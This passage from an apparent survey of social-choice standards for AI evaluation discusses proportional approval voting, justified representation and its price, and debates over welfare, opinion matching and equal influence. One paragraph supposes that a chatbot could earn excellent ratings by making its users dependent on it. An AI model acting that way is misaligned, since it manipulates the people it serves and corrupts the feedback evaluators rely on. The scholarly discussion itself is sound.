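| 1, 1/2, 1/3, … (PAV) | 6 | 4 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | 5 | 5 |
| 1, 0, 0, … (coverage) | 1 to 9 | The rest |

When weights fall too slowly, the majority gets more than its share, and when they fall too fast, group size stops mattering. Baychkov notes that PAV is the only rule of this kind that satisfies extended justified representation (EJR). When people divide into separate parties, as they do here, PAV gives the same result as the D'Hondt method, which many countries use to allocate parliamentary seats. PAV also resembles Nash welfare, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t grows at about the same rate as the logarithm of t.

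To see why PAV satisfies EJR, suppose it chose a slate that violated it. Then for some number ℓ, at least ℓ × n/k people all approve the same ℓ items, but each of them approves fewer than ℓ items on the slate. At least one of the items they agree on must be missing from the slate. Adding it would raise each person's contribution to the PAV score by at least 1/ℓ, for a total gain of at least n/k.

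The slate would then have one item too many. Removing an item lowers the score by 1/t for each person who approves it, where t is the number of items on the slate that person approves. Over all k + 1 items, these losses add up to t × 1/t = 1 for each person who approves at least one item, and 0 for everyone else. The total is at most n, so removing the item with the smallest loss lowers the score by at most n/(k + 1), which is less than the gain of n/k. The swap would raise the score, so the original slate can't have had the highest score.

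Compromise items can remove the conflict on a slate too. If there were ten more items that all 100 people approved, a slate of those items would have the most approvals, cover everyone and satisfy EJR. But approvals can't show whether people would have preferred their favorites.

No welfare function captures every idea of proportionality. Some voting theorists use a test that gives each person an equal budget. The supporters of each chosen item must be able to pay for it together, and the supporters of any item left out must not have enough money left to buy it. Baychkov cites a proof that no rule can always pass this test if it chooses a full slate based only on how many approved items each person gets and never passes up a change that would help someone and hurt no one.

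Baychkov's own rule changes PAV by leaving a place empty unless an item adds at least n/k to the score. Its slates can always be completed to meet the budget condition. A platform could also fill the empty places with the most approved remaining items, or with items that increase coverage.

### The price of justified representation

Requiring JR can reduce total approvals when the most approved items all appeal to the same people. Elkind and colleagues measure the loss with the *price of justified representation*, which is the best score of any slate divided by the best score of a slate that satisfies JR. A price of 1 means that requiring JR doesn't lower the best possible score, and a price of 2 means that it halves it.

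An example adapted from *A Quantitative Analysis of Multi-Winner Rules* (Lackner and Skowron, 2018) has 160 people and 16 places, so JR protects any ten people who approve the same item. Forty people approve the same 16 items. The other 120 form twelve groups of ten, and each group approves one item of its own.

| | Best slate without JR | Best slate with JR |
|---|---|---|
| Items the 40 people approve | 16 | 4 |
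| Items the twelve groups approve | 0 | 12 |
| Total approvals | 640 | 280 |
| Coverage | 25% | 100% |
| PAV score | 135 | 203 |

The price of JR here is 640/280, or about 2.3. The 40 people go from 16 approved items each to four, while the other 120 go from none to one. Total approvals count a person's sixteenth approved item the same as another person's first. PAV counts each further item for less, so it scores the JR slate higher. The JR slate also satisfies EJR, because the 40 people are a quarter of the population and get a quarter of the places.

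This is the worst possible case for a slate of 16. Brill and Peters (2023), in *Completing Priceable Committees*, prove that some slate satisfying JR always gets at least 2/√k − 1/k of the highest possible number of approvals. For 16 places that is 7/16, the same fraction as in this example. In the worst case, the highest possible number of approvals is therefore larger than the number the best JR slate gets by a factor of about half the square root of k, or slightly more. That factor is 1.8 for nine places and 5.3 for 100.

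Brill and Peters' guarantee also holds for EJR+, a stronger version of EJR that doesn't require a large group to agree on several items. Their method first adds items that large groups are entitled to, starting with the largest group, then fills any remaining places with the most approved items. Strong proportionality therefore loses no more approvals than JR in the worst case.

JR never reduces the highest possible coverage, as described earlier, but EJR can. Suppose a slate of ten items serves 20 people. Ten of them approve the same five items, and each of the others approves one item that nobody else does. EJR requires all five shared items, which leaves room for only five of the individual ones, so the slate covers 15 people. A slate with one shared item and nine individual ones covers 19. Elkind and colleagues prove that the ratio of the highest possible coverage to the highest coverage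 under EJR can approach 4/3 but never exceed it.

These limits assume that all approvals are equally valuable. *Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting with Candidate Qualities* (2026) considers items that differ in quality. Under one of its versions of JR, the best permitted slate with k places can have as little as about 1/k of the highest possible welfare, or about 6% for 16 places.

Finding the best slate that satisfies JR can also be hard. Elkind and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always find it or even get much closer to it than the worst-case limit. But they give a fast exact method for opinions that lie along a line, such as from left to right.

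### What justified representation costs in practice

The losses from requiring JR are typically much smaller than these limits. Elkind and colleagues simulated 100 elections by each of three methods, with 100 people, 100 items and ten places in each election. Each person approved about ten items on average. They then compared the best slates with and without the JR requirement.

| How people choose which items to approve | Approvals lost to JR | Approvals lost to full coverage |
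|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 12% |
| By closeness along a line | About 4% | 21.5% |
| By closeness on a plane | About 1.5% | 25% |

The last column shows the loss when the slate must satisfy JR and have maximum coverage. This loss is much larger because maximum coverage requires places for small groups and JR does not. When a slate already had to reach 80% of maximum coverage, adding JR caused no further loss in any of the three settings.

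Satisfying JR often lowers total approval only a little, because it uses only some of the places. *Justifying Groups in Multiwinner Approval Voting* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2021) shows that when people approve items at random, fewer than k/2 items are likely to be enough. The rest of the slate can then go to the most approved items.

Results for real comments are similar. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues used Americans' answers to ten questions about campus protests, collected on Remesh. About 300 people answered most of the questions. For each question, the researchers chose eight comments using three scores. The first was engagement. The second was *diverse approval*, the bridging score based on a comment's lowest approval rate in any political group. The third came from Perspective API, Google classifiers that rate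 a comment's text for qualities such as compassion and reasoning.

They then chose eight comments again. They used the simple method described earlier until the slate satisfied JR, then filled the remaining places with the highest-scoring comments. People count as unrepresented if they approve none of the eight.

| Score | Questions where JR held anyway | Unrepresented without the method | Unrepresented with it | Average price |
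|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 3 of 10 | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Diverse approval | 5 of 10 | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Perspective API | 10 of 10 | 5% | 2% | 1.18 |

These prices overstate the loss JR requires, because they measure the loss from one method, not from the best slate that satisfies JR. The clearest case is Perspective API, whose comments already satisfied JR on every question, so the true price is 1. The reported average of 1.18 doesn't match the paper's results for individual questions, which average 1.12. For the other two scores, counting the price as 1 wherever JR already held lowers both averages to about 1.03.

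Some of the benefit also comes from the method rather than from JR. On one question, the eight comments with the most approvals satisfied JR but left 10% of participants unrepresented, which JR permits because the threshold is 12.5%. The method reduced that to zero. A platform that chose the highest-scoring slate that JR allows would give up less of the score but might also represent fewer people.

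Another limitation is that the approvals are Remesh's predictions rounded to yes or no, which carries the risks described earlier. The researchers also reordered old comments without showing the new lists to anyone, so the study doesn't show how users would react.

### Why a few large groups keep the price low

Revel and colleagues offer a general explanation for the low prices they found. Suppose everyone belongs to one of γ groups, where γ < k and each group has an item that all its members approve. Choosing one such item per group gives everyone an item they approve, which satisfies JR, and leaves k − γ places for the items with the highest scores. Those items have at least (k − γ)/k of the best possible total score, so the price is at most k/(k − γ).

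With eight places and two groups, the limit is 1.33. The limit applies to any score that adds up over items and is never negative, including ratings for civility. On the campus-protest questions, the method never needed more than two comments to satisfy JR. The 160-person example has 13 groups and only 16 places, so the limit is 5.3 and representing the smaller groups takes most of the slate.

Because real groups are rarely unanimous, Revel and colleagues simulated two groups with opposite average opinions and changed how much opinions varied within each group. The price was close to 1 when the groups were united and rose as their members' opinions spread out. It fell again when opinions became very scattered, because few groups were large and united enough for JR to protect.

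Without such clusters, the price can be much higher for scores that don't simply count approvals. It can reach k for diverse approval, and it has no limit for scores based only on a comment's text. Suppose each of k equal groups approves a single, different comment, and a civility classifier scores all of those comments close to zero. JR requires all k comments, which fill the slate, so its total score is close to zero however civil the comments left out are. The researchers cite evidence that such classifiers disproportionately flag comments in African-American English and comments about experiences of racism.

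### Approval across camps

Choosing comments that appeal to opposing camps doesn't make JR unnecessary. Revel and colleagues show this with an example of 12 people in two camps of six and a slate of three comments.

| Comment | Approvals in camp 1 | Approvals in camp 2 | Diverse approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 3, 4 and 5 (each) | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |

Only two people approve comments 3, 4 and 5, and they approve all three. Diverse approval scores each comment by its approval in the less favorable camp, so these three comments score highest and fill the slate. The other ten of the 12 people approve nothing on it. Five of them agree on comment 1 and five on comment 2. The slate fails JR because a group of four that agrees on a comment is large enough to be entitled to representation.

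JR requires comments 1 and 2, which leaves one place for a comment with support in both camps. This reduces the total diverse-approval score from 1/2 to 1/6, a factor of 3, but raises total approvals from 6 to 14 and coverage from two people to all 12. In this case, the slate that satisfies JR is also better on welfare and coverage, and is worse only on the bridging score.

A comment on the slate with enough support across camps would remove the problem. If more than 1 − 1/k of the population approves it (87.5% for a slate of eight), too few people are left over to violate JR. Otherwise, a platform has to check whether enough of the people left out approve the same comment.

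Proportional representation has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure whether a slate connects people who disagree. *Selecting Interlacing Committees* (Dong, Bullinger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four people and slates of four items. One slate has two items that persons 1 and 3 approve and two that persons 2 and 4 approve. The other has one item for each of those pairs, one for persons 1 and 2, and one for persons 3 and 4. Everyone approves two items on either slate, so PAV gives both slates the same score. But the first slate splits the population into two pairs that share no approved items, while the second links all four people through overlapping pairs.

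Dong and colleagues propose counting the pairs of people who approve at least one of the same items on the slate. The first slate has two such pairs and the second has four. Here the second slate connects more pairs without any loss, but this isn't always possible. Suppose a rule always achieves at least a share α of the maximum number of pairs, and guarantees EJR to groups at least 1/β times the usual size. Dong and colleagues prove that α + β can't exceed 1. A rule that always achieves at least half the maximum number of pairs can therefore guarantee EJR only to groups at least twice the usual size.

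They also propose a second measure, which counts two people as connected if a chain of shared approvals links them through others. *Interlacing Committees with Edge-Expansion* (2026) objects that this measure can't distinguish a population in which everyone is directly linked from two camps joined by one fragile link.

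## Arguments over which standard captures serving a population

In the example with 100 people and three answers, the model that always gives the compromise has the highest mean utility, and the model that splits its answers 60–40 matches public opinion perfectly. To choose between these models, an evaluator needs not only their scores but also an argument about what it means to serve people. There are four main positions on how to judge a model: by its effects on people, by how closely it mirrors their opinions, by whether it gives them equal influence, or by whichever standard suits the task.

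### Scoring the effects on people

The argument for aggregate welfare runs as follows:

1. Serving people means making things go well for them.
2. Everyone's well-being matters equally.
3. Therefore, the best model is the one that does people the most good in total.

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that supports adding up utilities, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains and then criticizes. Suppose that every person, and the AI system itself, ranks gambles in the consistent way that expected utility theory requires. Suppose also that people agree about how likely each outcome is, and that the system ranks one option above another whenever everyone does. Then the system must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem does not specify the weights, but Harsanyi argued for equal ones by imagining someone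 who has to choose without knowing which person they will turn out to be.

That thought experiment counts against opinion matching. Suppose a population is split 60–40 and no compromise answer is available. Someone who didn't know which side they would be on would have a 60% chance of getting their preferred answer from a model that always gives the majority's answer, but only a 52% chance from a model that matches opinion. Caution wouldn't favor the second model, because both models have the same two possible outcomes for that person, the answer they prefer or the opposite one.

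If the same 40 of 100 people are in the minority on many questions, a model that always gives the majority's answer never gives them theirs on those questions, while a model that matches opinion gives them theirs 40% of the time. A cautious person might accept a lower average chance of getting their own answer to avoid the risk of never getting it.

In practice, evaluators rely on people's ratings and choices, which may be poor evidence of well-being. Sorensen and colleagues cite the philosopher John Tasioulas for the view that methods such as RLHF amount to "preference-based utilitarianism". They contrast this with a belief common in many modern societies that accepting competing values is good in itself.

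Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of preference that researchers often confuse. *Welfare preferences* concern what is good for the person who holds them. *All-things-considered preferences* also reflect moral and social reasons. *Elicited preferences* are what a particular study records. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. Adding up those answers may reasonably measure enjoyment, but the same users might judge the model differently if they considered the copyright holders.

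Similarly, if most annotators rating harm don't notice a form of discrimination, a model trained on their pooled judgments will probably reproduce it, however many annotators there are.

A model can also change people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a score based on expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that wins approval by shaping what they want. For example, a chatbot might get excellent ratings because it made its users dependent on it.

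One remedy is to estimate what people would want if they knew more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this works when preferences change because people have learned something. But preferences also change when people adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, or take up a new way of life. The later preferences may then be no better informed than the earlier ones, so the evaluator still has to decide which to count.

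A defender of aggregate welfare can reply that all of this concerns measurement, whereas the first premise is about how people's lives go, so a misleading rating is no evidence against it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar distinction between the procedure a system uses to combine preferences and the standard that makes an outcome right. They treat elicited preferences as information about what matters.

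But this reply makes the standard harder to apply, because an evaluator who distrusts ratings needs some other way to judge what is good for people, and may have to overrule what they say. Political theorists face the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, some judge constituents' best interests by the preferences they express, while others appeal to objective standards.

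Another objection is that a high mean can hide a badly served minority, as when PRISM's average welfare rose while non-white participants did worse. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) suggests an answer in its response to the economist Amartya Sen, who called this approach to social decisions very restrictive. The paper argues that a person's utility can include anything they care about, such as fairness to others.

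Suppose one reply has a utility of 1 for 60 people and 0 for the other 40, and a balanced reply has a utility of 0.55 for all 100 people. The table shows the total utility of each reply under three assumptions about the majority.

| How the 60 feel about the 40 getting nothing | One-sided reply | Balanced reply |
|---|---|---|
| They don't care | 60 | 55 |
| Each loses 0.1 | 54 | 55 |
| Each gains 0.1 | 66 | 55 |

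A mild dislike of unfairness is enough to make the balanced reply better. But the paper acknowledges that some people may want more inequality or favor discrimination, and their utilities count too. The minority's protection therefore depends on the majority's goodwill. It also depends on what evaluators ask raters, since someone rating how well a reply suits them may not be thinking about anyone else.

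An evaluator could protect the minority by choosing a different welfare function, but would then have to justify that choice. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) shows that when goods are divided among n people, only one method within a broad class of welfare functions always gives each person a share they value at 1/n or more of the whole, allowing for a shortfall of a few goods that depends only on n. That method is maximizing Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities. This result supports using Nash welfare only if the evaluator already thinks shares should be proportional. It also concerns goods that people divide up, whereas many people may have to share one model.

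*Value pluralism and AI value alignment* extends the problem to every stage of an evaluation, including the choices of whose values to use, how to measure them and how to combine them. It argues that many projects that claim to be collective lack democratic legitimacy because they haven't justified these choices. A supporter of aggregate welfare can fairly reply that the other standards also require choices, such as which reference population to use or how many places to put on a slate.

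Comparing one person's gains with another's losses also needs a justification. Sometimes the comparison is easy, as in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' example of someone who finds a mask inconvenient when going without one would make another person seriously ill. It is less obvious how to compare one user's irritation at a reply about abortion with another's relief.

### Mirroring the public

Opinion matching avoids comparing people's utilities. As a standard for serving a population, rather than a way of studying models, it rests on a different argument:

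1. A system that speaks to everyone shouldn't favor some people's views over others'.
2. It favors a view if it gives that view more often than the public holds it.
3. Therefore, it should give each view as often as the public holds it.

Proportional representation is appealing partly because it preserves variety. Sorensen and colleagues argue that AI systems should reflect human diversity because it is a desirable feature of societies, and cite evidence that unfairness grows when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. If millions of people asked one model about abortion and it always took the majority's side, the minority's view could become much less common in what people read, even if no single reply did any harm.

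Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that accurate descriptions of the public matter politically, because citizens need to recognize themselves in those descriptions in order to govern themselves, and must feel seen before they can consent to power. But they also require that people reflect on their views in light of other people's conflicting values. An ordinary opinion poll can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. Their subject is tools for describing collective opinion, so the argument applies less directly to a chatbot that answers one person at a time.

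Calling a model "representative" because it closely matches public opinion can overstate what the match achieves. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, find that people use the word to mean typical, proportionate, inclusive or accurate. They describe how the pollster George Gallup promoted his surveys in the 1930s and 1940s as a way to restore the voice of the common man. The surveys also served businesses, media companies and political parties, and being in a representative sample gave people no power over how anyone used their answers. Similarly, a model could match American opinion perfectly without giving Americans any say in how it behaves.

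In 1967, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished *descriptive representation*, which means resembling the people one represents, from *substantive representation*, which means acting on their behalf and in their interests. A delegate can do one without the other. In Pitkin's example, a man who is bad with numbers sends someone to a financial conference in his place, and he doesn't want his delegate to be just as bad with them. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* notes that German has separate words for the two ideas, *vertreten* for acting on someone's behalf and *darstellen* for portraying something.

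Opinion matching tests whether a model portrays the public accurately. Concluding that a model that does so also serves the public requires assuming that resembling people is a good way to act for them.

Chasalow and Levy give a historical case in which whether respondents needed to resemble the population depended on what they were asked to do. In the 19th century, the US Department of Agriculture relied on volunteers to estimate the crops in their area. It valued them for their good judgment, which set them apart from most farmers. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, the department began asking farmers to report only on their own farms. Each respondent now served as an example of farmers rather than a spokesperson for them, so it became important for those surveyed to resemble the rest.

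#### False and harmful opinions

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, show what can go wrong when a model mirrors opinion on a question of fact. In their example, based on a 2022 survey of American adults, 80% of people say the Earth is round, 10% say it is flat and 10% aren't sure. A model that drew its replies in these proportions would tell 100,000 of every million users that the Earth is flat. The share of people who believe something is poor evidence of whether it is true, particularly when better evidence is available.

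The usual reply is to confine mirroring to contested questions of value, where there may be no established answer. This keeps a model from repeating the belief that the Earth is flat, but many disputes combine facts and values. People who disagree about abortion law may also disagree about the medical effects of abortion, so somebody has to decide on which parts of the question the model should mirror public opinion.

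Some widely held values are also harmful. In the 1920s, researchers studying Muncie, Indiana, for the book *Middletown* asked schoolchildren whether it was true that "the white race is the best race on earth". In the results, which Chasalow and Levy reproduce, 66% of boys answered "true". A model that matched those boys' opinions would have endorsed white supremacy about two times in three. The researchers had also left out the answers of Black children, so the figure didn't accurately represent opinion in the schools. Santurkar and colleagues' warning about reproducing racist views applies even when the survey is sound.

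Relying on accurate data about the present can also hold back change. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the same premiums as white customers for two-thirds of the benefit, and justified this with data showing that Black Americans died younger. According to Chasalow and Levy, activists answered that data from a time so close to slavery might not describe the future, and that people had a right to equal treatment whatever the data showed. Someone could object to opinion matching in the same two ways, since opinions change and some claims shouldn't depend on how many people accept them.

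Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting a model to reasonable answers before matching the public's proportions. That would rule out the worst cases, but the model would then match only the part of the public whose views the developer considers reasonable.

#### One reply at a time

Even where every opinion is legitimate, a person who asks once hears only one of them. A model that matched American opinion on abortion would give each view in proportion to its support across all users, but no single user could see those proportions. Wagner and Abend conclude that drawing replies at random hides the variety it is supposed to represent.

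Wagner and Abend would rather the model described the range of opinion in a single reply. On abortion, it might report how many Americans hold each view. People on both sides could accept that as accurate, and everyone would get the same information. For a factual question, Wagner and Abend want the model to state how likely something is given the evidence, since a person who asks about the shape of the Earth isn't asking what other people believe.

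This answers the objection well, but it gives up the conclusion of the original argument. A model that always reports the same percentages doesn't give each view as often as the public holds it, and checking those percentages would test only the model's knowledge of public opinion. The answer also undermines the second premise, because the model avoids favoring any view without matching its answers to the public's.

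A supporter of opinion matching can limit the standard to simulation. Someone testing a survey about science needs about 10% of the simulated people to believe that the Earth is flat, and a model that corrected that belief would be useless for the test. Hardly anyone disputes this use, but it directly serves the researcher, and it serves the public only if the research benefits them.

### Equal claims to influence

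Supporters of proportional representation begin with the claims people have on an outcome they share:

1. People who share an outcome have equal claims to influence it.
2. If the outcome has k places, any 1/k of the people therefore have a claim to one of them.
3. So if that many people agree on an item, the outcome should include something for them.

The best argument for this view is the case of a permanent minority. Suppose 100 people put ten questions to a model, 60 of them prefer one answer to each question, and the model always gives the majority's answer. If different people are in the minority each time, everyone gets the answer they prefer about six times in ten, but if the same 40 people are always in the minority, they never do. Mean utility is 0.6 in both cases. But if an evaluator treats the ten answers as a slate, the second case fails justified representation, because the 40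 people agree on an alternative to every answer and approve none of the answers given.

*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* bases its argument on theories of deliberative democracy, which hold that political decisions are legitimate when they come from open and thoughtful public discussion. It cites the political scientists James Fishkin and Robert Luskin, who say that good deliberation gives attention to every point of view held by a significant part of the population. Justified representation (JR) specifies how large a group must be to count as significant.

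#### Groups without labels

To represent groups such as women or Latinos, an evaluator first has to decide which groups matter. Chasalow and Levy illustrate this difficulty with a Jorge Luis Borges story about an attempt to form a congress representing everyone in the world. One member might represent cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards, and the list of categories never ends. People who share a label can also differ from one another. The philosopher Iris Marion Young pointed out that a Latino representative might represent straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones.

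JR doesn't require choosing categories, because a group qualifies by approving the same item. A platform doesn't need to collect or guess anyone's race or religion, which might be illegal or invade their privacy. The groups also change with the subject, so a discussion of New York City's budget can have different groups from a discussion of basketball. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* adds that combining demographic labels can produce categories with little meaning, such as Jewish white men aged 18 to 35 who have a degree and live in a rural area.

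The paper's test on comments about campus protests supports this argument. When the researchers adjusted the engagement and diverse-approval rankings to ensure JR, more people on the left, in the center and on the right had a comment they approved of on all ten questions. The method didn't use anyone's political position. When the researchers adjusted the ranking based on the text-based civility score, all three groups gained on seven of the ten questions.

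Group labels are still sometimes useful. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge argues that disadvantaged groups have particular reasons to want representatives from their own group when they mistrust outsiders or haven't yet fully worked out their interests. Justified representation (JR) can't help people whose interests no item expresses, because they have nothing to approve.

#### Equal influence or equal satisfaction

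The premise about equal claims can also support more than one kind of proportionality. In *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism*, Peters and Skowron (2019) trace the disagreement to the 1890s, when Thiele and the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén argued over whose voting rule was better. Phragmén's rule gives every voter the same income in imaginary money, which voters spend together on candidates they approve. Peters and Skowron describe Phragmén's rule as distributing power fairly and Thiele's rule, PAV, as distributing welfare fairly.

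One of their examples has six people and 12 places. Three people approve the same three items, and each also approves one item of their own. The other three each approve three items that nobody else does.

| | Places for the three who agree | Places for the other three | Approved items per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phragmén's rule | 6 | 6 | 4 for those who agree, 2 for the others |
| PAV | 3 | 9 | 3 for everyone |

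Each slate gives people 18 approved items in total, and both satisfy extended justified representation. Phragmén's rule gives half the people half the places, and those who agree get more from their half because they can share items. PAV makes everyone equally satisfied, but three of the six people get nine of the 12 places. If each person has a claim to equal influence, as in the first premise, Phragmén's slate is fairer. Someone who cares about how well people do would choose PAV's slate.

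An example from Phragmén shows how the choice of rule could affect a summary of a debate. Suppose 3,000 people approve four items, 1,000 approve four others, and everyone approves a compromise. If the summary has room for five items, Phragmén's rule picks the compromise, three majority items and one minority item. PAV picks the compromise and all four majority items, because it counts the compromise as something the minority already has.

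Without a compromise, PAV would give the minority one of the five places. The minority loses that place by agreeing with the majority about something, which Phragmén considered a serious flaw. This discourages agreement, which is strange for an AI system meant to find common ground.

#### Thresholds, options and unacceptable views

The size a group must reach to be guaranteed a place depends on the number of places, which may have nothing to do with justice. If a designer makes room for an eleventh comment, the threshold for 1,000 people falls from 100 to 91. Supporters can reply that any rule must leave someone out when there are more groups than places, and equal shares are the least arbitrary way to decide. That justifies a threshold once the length of the slate is set, but the choice of length still needs its own justification. Random selection would at least give smaller groups a chance.

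Results also depend on which items are available. Suppose ten comments are selected to represent 1,000 people, 120 of whom share an opinion. If all 120 approve the one comment that expresses it, JR guarantees that at least one of them approves a selected comment. If two differently worded comments express the opinion and 60 of the 120 approve each, neither group reaches the 100 people needed for that guarantee. A system that writes its own statements, like Fish and colleagues', can reduce this problem if its model writes and predicts well enough.

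Platforms must also decide whose approvals count. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* discusses whether a comment section's population should be all of a site's users or only those who saw the post, and says the answer will probably differ between sites.

The hardest objection to proportional representation is that it also applies to false or hateful views. If 10% of people approve the statement that the Earth is flat, JR gives them the same claim to one of ten places as any other group that size. The slate can present each statement as an opinion that some people hold, without endorsing it, but including the statement can still create a false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest showing how much support or certainty each answer has, although they note that models struggle to do this.

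One alternative is to remove unacceptable items before applying JR. The guarantee then covers only the remaining items, and whoever chooses the filter has more influence than any group of voters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant may promote its user's interests only in ways that don't harm or endanger others, which might provide a principled filter. People can have an equal claim to influence without having a claim to harm others. This filter would exclude incitement to violence, but it's less clear whether it would exclude a false but harmless belief.

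### Different tasks, different tests

The remaining position rejects the search for a single standard:

1. People use AI models for different tasks.
2. What counts as doing a task well depends on what the task is for.
3. Therefore, different tasks call for different tests.

Sorensen and colleagues likewise think each of their own definitions suits a different domain. They say that matching a population's answers could help with studying a culture or with creative work, but might not suit customer support, where a company needs consistent replies.

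Political theorists have made similar arguments about human representatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Andrew Sabl's view that representatives' duties depend on their office. In his view, a US senator should sometimes resist unwise popular demands, while a community organizer's job is to press for the interests of a particular group. Russell Hardin denied that legislators should simply poll citizens to decide what to do, and compared their duties to professional ethics.

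Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply this idea to AI, arguing that developers should align a system with standards that fit its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. They think developers already do something like this, because annotators who judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless are applying criteria for a good assistant, even when researchers describe the results as human preferences.

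The table applies the idea to four tasks.

| Task | What a good result does | Most suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Advising one person | Helps them make their own decision | Effects on that person, and coverage of the main options |
| Summarizing a debate | Includes every substantial view | Coverage or proportional representation |
| Simulating a public | Predicts what people would say | Opinion matching |
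| Setting one shared rule | Gives people who disagree something they can accept | Disputed |

Opinion matching is the right standard when a model is used to simulate a population. The objection that it would have the model repeat false beliefs, such as that the Earth is flat, doesn't apply, because a simulation should reproduce the beliefs people hold. People's satisfaction with the answers and their claims to influence don't matter much for this use.

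Reader satisfaction is a poor test of summaries, because people may enjoy a summary that makes their own side look good. The remaining options are coverage, which can give a tiny group as much weight as a huge one, and the several forms of proportional representation. The right choice depends on whether the summary should show which views exist or how much support each one has.

Advice is more difficult. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that doesn't claim to be certain about a person's values, admits when two options are hard to compare, and helps the person choose without choosing for them. Sorensen and colleagues recommend including every reasonable view, because models often give confident but inconsistent advice that affects people's judgments. These recommendations usually agree, but someone who has to decide today may do better with one clear suggestion than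 with six perspectives. Scoring replies by their effect on the person could therefore favor one that leaves out reasonable views.

None of the three standards works well for setting a shared rule, such as whether a model should refuse a certain type of request from everyone. Maximizing mean welfare can sacrifice a minority's interests. Opinion matching would amount to choosing the rule at random. Justified representation (JR) offers hardly any protection when only one rule can be chosen.

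Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead suggest judging a rule by whether the people affected could agree to it on fair terms. In some versions of this view, developers must justify a rule to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. For the model that writes copyrighted stories, this might give copyright holders a veto, even though most users would enjoy the stories.

People may not reach any agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers could use rules people would agree to if they negotiated. They also expect people to agree on a limited set of rules more easily than on a way to compare everyone's preferences. They add that people don't need to agree where one person's use of AI hardly affects anyone else, because each can use a system that suits them. These replies are reasonable, but someone still has to predict what people would agree to and decide which objections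 are reasonable. Letting people use different systems also doesn't help with the default behavior of a popular model, which most of its users share.

Revel and Pénigaud argue that there is no collective will for the right method to discover, because every poll, algorithm or summary depends on its designers' choices. In their view, the results can help people understand each other and think about what they want, but shouldn't bind them. On this view, even a summary that represented everyone fairly would not give a developer the authority to impose a rule. In politics, that authority usually comes from a procedure such as an election, which also lets citizens remove a representative who serves them badly.

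Dividing the question by task also leaves open who decides what the task is. A person who types "Should abortion be legal?" might want help thinking it through, a summary of the debate, or the model's own view. A developer who sees the product as a personal assistant has a reason to score its effects on each user, while one who sees it as a source of public information has a reason to score coverage. Users and critics can dispute either description, probably for the same reasons that divide supporters of the three standards. For example, someone who worries about permanent minorities will want to treat a popular model's answers as an outcome everyone shares, even if its developer calls each conversation private advice.
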